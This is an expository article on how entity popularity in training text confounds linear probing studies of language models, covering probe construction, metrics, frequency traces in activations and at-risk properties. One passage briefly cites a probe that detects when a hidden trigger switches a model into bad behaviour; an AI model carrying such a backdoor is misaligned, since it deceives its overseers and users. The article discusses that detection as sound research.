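# Entity popularity as a confound in probing studies of language models

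## Probes, entities and the problem of frequency

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. It also learns a good deal about the people, places, organisations and works that the text mentions. Researchers often study this knowledge with a probe, a simple classifier or regression that they train to predict some property from the numbers the model computes internally. If a probe can recover a city's location from the numbers the model computes while processing the city's name, the natural conclusion is that the model represents where the city is.

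That conclusion can be wrong for a reason specific to entities, meaning particular things that have a name. Some entities appear in the training text millions of times, most appear rarely, and the model's internal numbers partly reflect this difference. If the property being probed correlates with fame, a probe can score well just by distinguishing famous entities from obscure ones. This matters because researchers use probe scores as evidence about what models represent, as *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) does for geography and history. Others propose using probes to detect hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), the subject of *Detection Without Correction* (2026). A detector that measured only fame would pass false claims about famous entities and flag true claims about obscure ones.

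### How a probe is built

A model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that older systems gave each word a single fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant a riverbank or a financial institution. Modern models pass the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every vector based on the words around it. The vectors at each layer are the model's activations. In Llama-2, the family of models that Gurnee and Tegmark mainly studied, each activation vector has 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model.

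Their study is a good example of how to build a probe. They compiled lists of entities with known labels, including 39,585 places around the world with their latitude and longitude, and 37,539 historical figures with their year of death. They fed each name to the model, sometimes after a short prompt, and saved the activations at the last token of the name. The last token is a sensible choice because these models process text from left to right, so the activations at "New" can't distinguish New York from New Zealand until the model has also processed "York" or "Zealand".

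Doing this for every entity at one layer gives a table A with one row per entity and one column per number in the vector. The labels form a second table, Y. A linear probe is then a set of weights W that turns activations into predictions by multiplying and adding, so that the prediction is AW. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights by ridge regression, which minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The left-hand term is the squared error of the predictions. The right-hand term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty like this, a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training examples. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a person is a politician, the usual probe is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a score between 0 and 1.

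Finally, researchers test the probe on held-out entities, which were not used to fit it. They normally repeat the whole procedure at every layer and plot the scores.

Probing does not change the model, which only supplies the vectors. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that the score depends equally on the choice of probe and on the dataset used for probing, and that the effect of the dataset's size and composition is "not well studied". For entities, composition means which entities the dataset includes, so their popularity can affect the score.

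### Accuracy, AUROC and R²

Three measures account for most of the scores in this literature.

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. Whether an accuracy of 87% is good depends on how common each label is. If 80% of the people in the held-out set are athletes, labeling everyone an athlete already gives an accuracy of 80%.

AUROC avoids this problem because guessing gives 0.5 regardless of how many examples each class has. It is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe for politicians gives two politicians scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two athletes 0.6 and 0.2. The politician scores higher in three of the four possible politician-athlete pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

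For numerical targets such as latitude, R² is the share of the target's variance that the probe's predictions explain. It equals one minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average. For three cities at latitudes 10, 30 and 50, guessing the average of 30 gives squared errors of 400, 0 and 400, totalling 800. A probe that predicts 14, 28 and 46 has squared errors of 16, 4 and 16, totalling 36, so its R² is 1 − 36/800, or about 0.96. On held-out data, R² can be negative if the probe does worse than guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for world places reached an R² of 0.911 on the largest Llama-2 model.

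Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw probe score can't be interpreted without knowing the floor, which is the score that a declared set of simple inputs would reach without the model's activations. An R² of 0.6 means something different when the floor is 0.1 than when it is 0.55. For probes on entities, one obvious candidate for the simple input is how often the entity is mentioned.

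### The long tail

Some entities are mentioned far more often than others in the text used to train language models. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) counted the names of entities from Wikidata5M, a subset of the Wikidata knowledge base, in Dolma, an 11-terabyte collection of text that the research institute Ai2 released along with its OLMo language models. About two-thirds of the entities with English names appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times. This distribution is long-tailed, meaning that a few entities are very common and many are rare. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) found the same pattern separately for people, places, organisations, works of art and products in a later OLMo training set of 7.4 trillion tokens.

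Entity frequencies are similarly skewed in small collections. *KALA* (2022) reports that in NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, more than 20,000 of some 60,000 entities occur exactly once, while CNN occurs about 20,000 times. Frequencies are also skewed in collections that contain only well-known entities. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts 441 million mentions of China in the training text of OLMo-2 and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. Luxembourg is obscure for a country, but it is still mentioned more often than almost all other entities.

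*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) marks up English Wikipedia with about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities, an average of somewhat under 60 mentions each. In data like these, an average is a poor guide to how often the most and least popular entities are mentioned.

For the same reason, researchers usually work with the logarithm of the count. On an ordinary scale that runs up to China's 441 million, an entity with 50 mentions and one with 5,000 sit at practically the same point. In base-10 logarithms, the values are 1.7 for 50 mentions, 3.7 for 5,000, 6.8 for Luxembourg and 8.6 for China, and each step of 1 means ten times as many mentions. Models' accuracy also seems to change with multiples of the count. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention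 both the subject and the answer of a trivia question. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% to above 55% as that number went from 10 to 10,000. Ten thousand extra documents would make a large difference to accuracy on a question that started with 10, but probably a negligible one if it started with a million.

### Frequency as a confound

Suppose a researcher builds a probe for "politician" to test whether a model represents occupation. In the dataset, most of the famous people are politicians and most of the obscure ones are athletes. A probe that detects only fame will label most people correctly. It will mislabel obscure politicians and famous athletes, but there are few of them, so its overall accuracy will still look good.

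Frequency is a confound here, meaning that it is correlated with both the label and the activations, so a probe can succeed by detecting frequency instead of the property being studied. Both correlations are necessary. If politicians and athletes were equally famous, fame would not help distinguish them, and if the activations contained no information about fame, the probe could not use it.

Testing on held-out entities does not rule out this confound. The held-out people come from the same list as the training people, so fame predicts occupation just as well among them. A held-out test can show that the probe has found a pattern that carries over to new names, but not whether that pattern reflects occupation or fame.

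The example is invented, but real labels can also be related to how often an entity is mentioned. Chan and colleagues found that how often a country is mentioned correlates with its area at r = 0.62, with both on a log scale. A straight-line fit from mentions alone would therefore have an R² of about 0.38 for the logarithm of area, without using any geography. The relationship can be stronger when the label concerns the model's own knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) groups questions by the popularity of their subject, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency, and reports correct answers to 5% of questions in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular. Any probe that learns to separate correct answers from wrong ones on such data could use popularity as a shortcut. Studies that contrast real people with invented ones face an extreme version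 of this problem, because an invented name hardly ever appears in the model's training data. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, lists this among its limitations and notes that rare tokens disturb activations by themselves.

### Probes that memorise

Critics of probing have concentrated on two other problems, and the standard remedies address those.

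A probe may learn the task by itself. Given enough parameters and training examples, a classifier can memorise which word goes with which label, and its accuracy then reflects its own capacity more than the information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. Their main case was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe uses activations from ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Since these tags are arbitrary, a probe can do well only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

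| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes score almost the same on real tags, but the neural network does nearly as well on nonsense tags, so its score of 97.3 is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on the real task by a tenth of a point and raised selectivity to 16.6.

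Random labels do not reveal a frequency confound, because they are unrelated to frequency. Suppose the fame-detecting probe for "politician" gets 80% on a list that is half politicians. If coin flips replace the true labels, fame no longer predicts the label, and the same probe drops to about 50% on new people. Its selectivity is therefore 30 points, higher than the linear probe's in the table, even though it detects fame and not whether someone is a politician. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". High selectivity is fair evidence against memorisation, but the survey's general claim is too strong. The survey itself mentions word frequency as a cue that a part-of-speech probe might be exploiting.

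Entity probes raise a further difficulty, because a proper test set contains no names from the training set. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on the control task only for words it was trained on. Every entity probe should therefore score near chance on that task, and selectivity becomes ordinary accuracy minus a constant. Detecting the confound requires a comparison with frequency itself. Conditional probing, for example, measures how much activations improve on a baseline that already includes frequency.

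### Decodable and used

The other familiar problem is that a property may be decodable but not used. It is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, and used if it affects what the model goes on to do. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with 78% to 83% accuracy (chance was 50%), about the same as for models trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In a separate comparison, probes recovered tense with only 60% to 63% accuracy from models that started with random vectors.

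To test whether a model uses a property that a probe detects, researchers remove the direction the probe found from the activations, or swap it between inputs, and see whether the model's output changes. Belinkov's review describes experiments of this sort by Elazar and colleagues, in which high probe accuracy did not reliably predict that removing the property would have a large effect on the model.

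An intervention still does not show what the direction represents, because models also use frequency. Early in training, a model asked whether France or Brazil is larger tends to answer France, which its training text mentions about three times as often. Chan and colleagues found that this tendency weakens with further training but never quite disappears. If a probe for "large country" actually tracked frequency, removing its direction could well change the model's answers about size, and the experiment would seem to confirm the wrong label.

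Popularity remains a confound even when a probe is meant only as a detector, with no claim that the model uses the information it decodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues, reasonably, that detection needs only decodable information. Its example is a probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues that detects when a hidden trigger has switched a model into bad behaviour, with an AUROC above 0.99. But the decoded information has to be about the property the probe is meant to detect. A hallucination detector that has learned fame instead of truth will fail when the model answers wrongly about a famous entity or correctly about an obscure one.

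## How frequency leaves a trace in a model's activations

Activations reflect frequency in two ways, which have quite different consequences for a probe.

One possibility is that the activations encode frequency itself. The vectors for famous entities might be longer than those for obscure ones, or lie further along some direction. This makes false success possible, because a probe for "politician" could score well by detecting only fame.

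In the second, frequency affects how well the activations encode other facts. A model that has processed thousands of passages about Miles Davis probably represents his instrument in a form that a probe can read, but it may not do so for an obscure session musician who appeared in only three. A probe that works on Davis and fails on the session musician is still reading the right property, but its average score depends on who is in the test set. If the probe is right about 95% of well-known musicians and 55% of obscure ones, it scores 91% on a test set that is nine-tenths well known, and 59% on one that is nine-tenths obscure.

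### Popularity in entity embeddings

The most direct test of the first effect is to train a probe to predict frequency. Runge and Hovy (2020), in *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information*, did this for eight kinds of entity embedding, each a single vector per entity. Some were static embeddings, learned from the words or links around an entity's mentions. Two were averages of the final-layer activations of BERT, an early language model, over the first 512 words of the entity's Wikipedia article.

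They measured popularity by the number of links to an entity from Wikipedia pages. They trained a linear regression to predict the logarithm of this number, and a classifier to sort entities into four bins (1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and over 1,000 links). Other classifiers picked which of two entities had more links. Some of these used any pair, while others used only pairs in which one entity had 2, 5 or 10 times as many links as the other. They used only 500 training examples per label because they wanted to find information that a simple probe could pick up easily.

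| Embedding | Regression error | Four bins | Any pair | 2× gap | 5× gap | 10× gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec (words and links) | 0.84 | 62.6 | 66.5 | 75.8 | 84.1 | 87.3 |
| BERT-Large (article text) | 0.97 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 75.8 | 85.1 | 92.7 |
| Ganea and Hofmann (words near mentions) | 1.03 | 60.3 | 68.1 | 80.1 | 87.2 | 95.0 |
| Recurrent network (words near mentions) | 1.04 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 73.4 | 90.2 | 95.6 |
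| BigGraph (database of facts) | 1.21 | 43.4 | 56.9 | 59.2 | 68.1 | 78.8 |
| Guessing | 1.15 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The regression column gives the root mean squared error, so lower is better. The other columns give F1 scores, which are close to accuracy here because the classes are of equal size. Guessing the average gives an error of 1.15, so an error of 0.84 corresponds to an R² of about 0.47, and BERT-Large's 0.97 to about 0.29. None of these embeddings gives a precise count, but most of them separate an entity from another with ten times as many links about nine times out of ten, which is accurate enough for a probe to use as a shortcut.

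The BERT result is weaker evidence than it looks because the input was a whole passage about the entity. An article about a head of state opens differently from one about a hamlet, and a probe could infer fame from that difference even if neither name appeared in BERT's training data. The static embeddings don't have this problem because their vectors come from how the entity appears across all of Wikipedia.

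Runge and Hovy also looked for false success in their own factual probes, which picked the larger of two places or the organisation with the higher revenue. The larger place had more links in 60% to 70% of pairs, and the organisation with the higher revenue had more links in 65%. They suggest that popularity may have helped the embeddings that did best. It can't be the whole explanation, because always choosing the place with more links would be right 60% to 70% of the time, while BERT-Large reached 76.0 on population even when both places were of the same type (two villages, for example).

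Frequency raises a probe's score substantially only if it is both easy to read from the vectors and closely related to the label. The recurrent network's vectors had the best score on pairs with a tenfold gap, yet their scores on area and population were between 48.6 and 56.3, close to chance. On ordinary pairs, the probe found the more-linked entity only 61% of the time. If that entity is the larger one in 65% of pairs, and the two rates are independent, then guessing that the probe's choice is the larger entity would be correct in 0.61 × 0.65 + 0.39 × 0.35, or about 53%, of pairs.

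### Vector length

One often-mentioned trace of frequency is the length, or norm, of the activation vector. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* cites earlier work for the claim that entities which appear more often in training have activations with larger norms. That work, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* by Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), is about distorted inputs rather than entity frequency. They trained networks on images of digits and everyday objects, then tested them on increasingly rotated or noisy versions. In the later layers, the vectors shrank as the distortion increased. They attribute this to a trained network's weights responding most strongly to the directions that its training inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of it.

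A rare name might affect the norm of a model's activations the way a rotated digit does, but this is a guess. Kang and colleagues compared norms for ordinary and distorted images, not for common and rare names.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* compares correct answers by LLaMA-3-8B with two kinds of wrong answer. When the model answered wrongly while making little use of the subject's name, the norm of the subject's activations was about 5% smaller in the middle layers than for correct answers. When it answered wrongly but relied on the name, the norm was about the same as for correct answers. Wrong answers of the first kind made up 94% of all answers about the least popular subjects and 34% of those about the most popular. Smaller norms were therefore associated with less popular subjects, but this comparison can't separate the effect of low frequency from that of lack of knowledge.

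The evidence is more direct for single tokens, where the relationship between frequency and vector length doesn't have a consistent sign. According to *Norm-Based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Schakel and Wilson found in 2015 that frequent words had short vectors in a simple word-embedding model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes the same negative relationship, though it is much weaker in one of the model families tested.

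Language models use vectors both to represent incoming tokens and to score possible next tokens. Some models keep these vectors in separate input and output tables, while others use a single table for both. When the tables are separate, the relationship between a token's frequency and the norm of its vector can differ between them. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that early in OLMo-1B's training, norms in the output table rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and fell at higher frequencies, while norms in the separate input table had hardly moved from their starting values. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that for one group of byte tokens in Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation between norm and frequency was −0.65 in the input table and 0.55 in the output table.

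A researcher therefore can't assume that a long vector means a common entity, and has to check the relationship for each model and layer. Rescaling every vector to the same length doesn't remove the problem. Probes still predict popularity from Ganea and Hofmann's embeddings, which all have length 1. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found something similar inside a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. After a normalisation step that makes the token vectors equal in length, the scores that one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) gave to tokens still had a rank correlation of −0.68 with their frequency.

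### Frequency as a direction

If frequency can still be detected when all vectors have the same length, it must affect their direction. Gong and colleagues observed this in static embeddings in 2018, where rare words lay in a different region from common ones. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports the same separation at different layers of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. It also reports that rare tokens had more unusual activations, although this relationship weakened towards the upper layers.

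The result is much stronger in more recent models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) used ridge regression to predict the log frequency of the current token from its middle-layer activations. Across eight models, from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B, the R² on held-out articles was between 0.915 and 0.945. When they used only the activation norm as a predictor, the R² was never above 0.013.

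These R² values probably overstate how well an entity probe could do. Delisle and Tan split their data by article, so common tokens appear in both the training and the test articles. A probe that recognises "the" can return the frequency it learned for that token, whereas a probe tested on new names has to generalise from other names. The low R² for the norm does not rule out a relationship with frequency, because a straight-line fit misses curved relationships and a few extremely large values dominate the norm in many of these models. In Pythia-1.4B, one axis accounts for almost all the variation in norm. A token's distance from the average along that axis has a rank correlation with frequency of about 0.54, even though the norm's R² is close to zero.

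Another kind of frequency direction is easy to confuse with this one. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) identifies a direction, spread over many neurons, that controls how far a model's predictions lean towards words that are common in general. That direction concerns the word the model is about to predict, whereas a probe on "Luxembourg" would need a direction for the frequency of the name the model has just processed.

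For whole entities, the best evidence from current models is behavioural. Mozafari and colleagues repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of two entities was more popular, turned the answers into rankings, and compared these with counts from the models' own training data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation averaged 0.795 over five types of entity. The sample raised this figure, because it included only the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned of 5,000 entities of each type. The correlation was 0.509 within the most-mentioned group and 0.308 within the least-mentioned group. As with the older embeddings, the information is good enough to distinguish famous entities from obscure ones but much less reliable for finer distinctions.

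If a model's answers reflect an entity's popularity, some of the activations it computes them from must contain that information. These may not be the activations at the entity's name, where researchers usually apply probes, because the model could first recall that someone was a president and then infer that he is popular.

### Frequency and linear representations of facts

The second effect concerns facts other than frequency, and the most detailed evidence for it comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found that a simple linear formula closely matches how the model gets from the subject to the object for some relations, such as a country and its largest city, but usually not for others, such as a star and its constellation. Merullo and colleagues asked whether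 frequency explains the difference.

The formula is called a linear relational embedding. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", where Miles Davis is the subject and "trumpet" is the object the model should predict. Let s be the activation vector for the subject at a middle layer, and o the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object. Between them lies a long nonlinear computation, F(s, c), where c is the rest of the prompt. The method approximates it by

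o ≈ Ws + b.

W is the average, over eight example subjects, of the derivative ∂F/∂s, which describes how a small change in s changes o. b is the average of F(s, c) − (∂F/∂s)s over the same subjects. Hernandez and colleagues found that this W underestimates the strength of the relationship, so the method also multiplies W by a constant.

Two scores measure how good the approximation is. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the formula predicts the same object as the model. Causality is the share of edits calculated from the formula that change the model's answer as intended. For example, to change the answer for Miles Davis from "trumpet" to "guitar", the researcher uses an approximate inverse of W to calculate the change to s that should produce the new answer, then runs the model with the changed vector. Merullo and colleagues mostly relied on causality, since faithfulness can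 be high just because a model predicts the same word very often, as it may early in training.

A linear relational embedding is computed from the model's own derivatives, whereas a linear probe is fitted to labels. Both have the same form, so if one W works for nearly all subjects of a relation, a probe with suitable weights should be able to decode the object from the subject's activations.

#### Counting and correlations

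Co-occurrence frequency, or how often the subject and object appear together, matters most here. Most tools count co-occurrences within whole documents, but training software often cuts documents into shorter sequences, and a model never processes the two halves of a cut document together. Merullo and colleagues therefore rebuilt the training batches of OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B and counted a co-occurrence whenever both terms fell in the same sequence, for about 10,000 terms in roughly 2 trillion tokens. This gave them counts at eight points in training. For a third model, GPT-J, they had only document-level counts for the complete training set.

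Across relations, causality correlated with average co-occurrence frequency at r = 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Causality scores were consistently above 0.9, which they treat as nearly perfectly linear, once a relation's average co-occurrence count passed a threshold:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
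| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, it made little difference how early in training a relation's pairs had co-occurred often enough. If they had done so by 41 billion tokens, the relation usually had a good linear formula by then. The smallest model needed the most exposure, although three models are too few to establish that model size has an effect.

These results do not prove that frequency causes linearity. Proving it would require retraining models on altered data, which Merullo and colleagues note was too expensive. There are also exceptions. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, but causality for that relation was only 44%, and a star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times on average. The model evidently encodes these facts in some form that a single linear formula doesn't capture.

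The thresholds are also averages over whole relations. They suggest that a probe for a country's largest city should work better than a probe for a star's constellation. They don't show that common pairs within one relation are readable and rare ones are not, which would have to be true for frequency to explain uneven success on a single test set.

Evidence about individual facts comes from what models can recall. Gottesman and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on their annotated copy of Wikipedia and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Accuracy was 7.4% overall but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together. Recall is usually correlated with readability by a linear probe, though the two are distinct. In the final OLMo models that Merullo and colleagues tested, accuracy and causality differed by 11 percentage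 points on average.

Some properties depend much less on frequency. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020) tested how well BERT, GPT-2 and another model handled the grammar of different nouns. Although the nouns' frequencies spanned more than four orders of magnitude, frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in performance. This is probably because a model can apply general grammatical patterns to a noun after a few examples, whereas no general pattern gives a particular person's birthplace. Probe success should therefore vary most with frequency for arbitrary facts about individuals, and less for properties that a model can infer from a name or from similar entities.

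#### Estimating frequency from linearity

If frequency predicts how linear a relation is, linearity should also help predict frequency. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were four linearity scores (faithfulness, causality and a variant of each), the language model's accuracy and the probability the model gave to the correct answer. On relations left out of training, the forest estimated the object's frequency to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Without the linearity scores, this rate fell by about 30 percentage points.

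The forest predicted co-occurrence frequency only slightly better than guessing the average, even though co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with causality. This may be partly because co-occurrence counts in this dataset cluster tightly around their average, which makes the average hard to beat.

Individual estimates could be far off. A random forest trained on OLMo and applied to GPT-J estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, but 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. The true count was 27,094.

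The forest that produced the 70% figure takes measures of linearity as inputs. One of them, causality, requires editing activations and running the model again. An ordinary probe receives one activation vector and none of these scores, so the 70% figure does not prove that probes can read frequency from activations.

Poorly encoded facts may still leave a trace that a probe can use. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports that when models gave wrong answers that made little use of the subject, their activations at the last token of the prompt were unusually similar to one another. At layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B, the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) was about 0.5 for these answers, compared with about 0.2 for correct ones. When a model has little to retrieve about a subject, its activations seem to stay close to a generic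 pattern set by the wording of the question. Since these subjects are mostly obscure, a probe that learned the generic pattern would also be detecting low frequency. This is a particular problem for probes of entity familiarity, because a model's ignorance of an entity and the rarity of the entity's name could produce similar activations.

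## When frequency can pass for a semantic property

The argument against taking a high probe score at face value has three premises:

1. The activations contain information about how often the training text mentions an entity.
2. In the probing dataset, this frequency is correlated with the label.
3. Nothing in the probe's training stops it from using frequency.

If a probe could have achieved its score by using frequency, the score alone doesn't show whether the activations encode the property. A probe for "politician" may be using occupation, frequency or both.

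### Testing the premises

To reject the claim that frequency is readable from a set of activations, a researcher would have to train a frequency probe on them and find that it does no better than guessing. This is unlikely in current models, since Delisle and Tan predicted a token's log frequency with an R² above 0.9, but it could happen at a particular layer or with names that are all about equally common.

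The correlation between frequency and the label is easier to check, and it varies a lot between datasets. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, paired entities from ten categories and checked how often the one with more page views also had the higher value. The more popular country had the larger population in 68% of pairs, and the more popular city in 63%. For the height of buildings the figure was 50%, no better than chance. For the atomic number of chemical elements it was only 24%, because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the best known. Atomic number is still the most strongly confounded with popularity of the ten properties, because a probe can learn a negative relationship as easily as a positive one, and always choosing the less popular element would be right 76% of the time.

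This correlation is a property of the dataset, so a different sample can remove it. Lehmann and colleagues kept equal numbers of every combination of four yes-or-no features, one of which was whether the larger entity was also the more popular. Popularity then predicted the right answer exactly half the time. The balanced dataset was much smaller. For the smallest Llama model, they kept 6,336 of 22,860 city comparisons but only 90 of 4,703 country comparisons. The method also balances only the features that the researcher thought to measure. Balancing a probe's training examples means that learning frequency no longer helps it fit the labels, and balancing the test examples shows whether it has learned frequency anyway.

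The remaining premise is that training does not stop the probe from using frequency. An ordinary probe learns whatever lowers its error, and the ridge penalty may even favour frequency, because it penalises large weights and a probe needs only small weights to use a direction along which the activations vary widely. Rejecting this premise would require either a different training procedure or evidence that the finished probe ignores frequency, for example that a "politician" probe gives famous and obscure athletes similar scores. A different procedure could delete the frequency direction from the activations before fitting the probe, but if the property partly shares that direction, this would remove some of the property too.

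For numerical targets, we can estimate how much frequency could help a probe. If the probe's errors in predicting frequency are unrelated to the label, the R² it can reach through frequency is the R² for predicting frequency from activations multiplied by the R² for predicting the label from frequency. For example, mentions alone explain about 38% of the variance in the log of a country's area. A probe that predicted log mentions with an R² of 0.47, the figure for Wikipedia2Vec's link counts, would reach about 0.18 on log area. Even a perfect prediction of frequency would give only 0.38, so a linear probe that reached 0.8 would have to be using other information as well.

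### Nuisance, cause or target

Whether a researcher should adjust for frequency depends on how frequency is related to the target.

When a probe targets occupation, frequency is a nuisance variable. Frequency affects the activations, and the probe is meant to establish whether occupation does too. Occupation and frequency are linked mainly through the choice of people on the list, so resampling or statistical adjustment can break the link without losing anything of interest.

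Population is a slightly different case, because its link to frequency exists in the world and not only on the list. Large cities get written about more, so population affects frequency, which affects the activations. Activations that encoded only frequency would still carry some information about population, but a probe that relied on them would probably rank Venice above a Chinese city of several million people that English texts rarely mention. Adjusting for frequency is still appropriate if the claim is that the model has learned how many people live in each place.

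When the target is whether the model knows an entity, frequency is a cause of the target, because models mostly know about entities from processing text about them. That knowledge then affects the activations. Frequency may also affect the activations directly, which is the effect that can mislead a probe. Adjusting for frequency removes this direct effect along with some of the knowledge that the probe is supposed to measure.

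Suppose a model knows 90% of the common entities in a test set and 10% of the rare ones, with equal numbers of each. A classifier that sees only whether an entity is common or rare would predict which entities the model knows with an AUROC of 0.90. A perfect knowledge probe could improve on that by only 0.10, even if it ignored frequency. A small improvement over frequency is therefore weak evidence against a knowledge probe, though it would count heavily against an occupation probe.

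The strength of this causal link depends on the model, so a correction for popularity that suits one model could be badly wrong for another. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided entities into three groups by how many Wikidata statements they had, then measured the precision and recall of what models could state about them. From the least to the most popular group, DeepSeek V3.2's recall rose from 0.35 to 0.47 and its precision from 0.37 to 0.48. Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed at about 0.09 and its precision between 0.43 and 0.46.

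When the target is fame or familiarity, frequency is nearly the target itself. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) defines familiarity as the likelihood that a model encountered related claims or entities during pretraining. Adjusting for frequency would leave almost nothing to measure. The probe could still be detecting something else that distinguishes unfamiliar names, such as odd spelling. To limit this, Dies and colleagues generated one set of invented statements whose bigrams (pairs of adjacent units of text) had the same distribution as in statements about well-known fiction.

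### Which properties are most at risk

Frequency is a single number, so it is most useful for predicting labels that are binary or ordered. It could help a probe separate Americans from everyone else, but could hardly help it tell a Peruvian from a Bolivian. The risk of confounding also depends on how strongly the label is related to frequency and whether the probe has a better signal. The ratings below are judgements based on these factors, not measurements.

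| Property | How it is related to frequency | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real or invented | Invented names hardly ever occur in training text | Very high |
| City or country population | Larger places usually get more mentions | High |
| True or false | The names in a true statement usually co-occur more | High, through pairs of names |
| Date | Depends on who or what is on the list | Moderate |
| Nationality | English text covers some countries much more than others | Moderate to low |
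| Gender in biographies | Depends on the list, and first names usually reveal gender | Low |

How a person's dates correlate with fame depends on which list of people a study uses. A list of everyone with an encyclopedia article includes many obscure people from recent decades, while the people from antiquity are mostly those whose fame has lasted, so earlier dates go with greater fame. On a list of celebrities, the relationship may well be reversed. The section on probes for place and time covers the literature on death years and coordinates.

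A probe can be unreliable even when the risk from frequency is low. A nationality probe, for example, can do well by using the spelling of surnames or the words that usually surround a person's name. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, argues that decoding alone can't distinguish a model's representation of a property from information already available in fixed word associations. This objection is broader than the one about frequency. Associations with Italian football clubs are real evidence that a player is Italian, whereas a mention count contains nothing about Italy.

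### Probes for population

Researchers have decoded population from language for over a decade. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used static embeddings learned from a 100-billion-token news corpus to predict facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities. They held out a fifth of each list for testing. They scored numerical predictions by how far each one moved a country from its correct rank among all countries, as a fraction of the list. The error for population was 0.25, compared with 0.42 for always predicting the training average.

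That average was their only baseline for numerical facts, and they did not control for frequency. Some of their other results suggest that frequency was not the main source of information:

| Attribute | Error from the average | Error from embeddings | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | 0.27 | 0.11 | 59% |
| Population | 0.42 | 0.25 | 40% |
| Total GDP | 0.34 | 0.22 | 35% |

If the regressions had mostly relied on frequency, they should have predicted totals best, because large countries are mentioned more often. Instead, they predicted GDP per person better. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to writers discussing whether a country is rich or developed, which the embeddings pick up from the surrounding words. However, the results for population were more like those for total GDP, so frequency could account for more of the population results.

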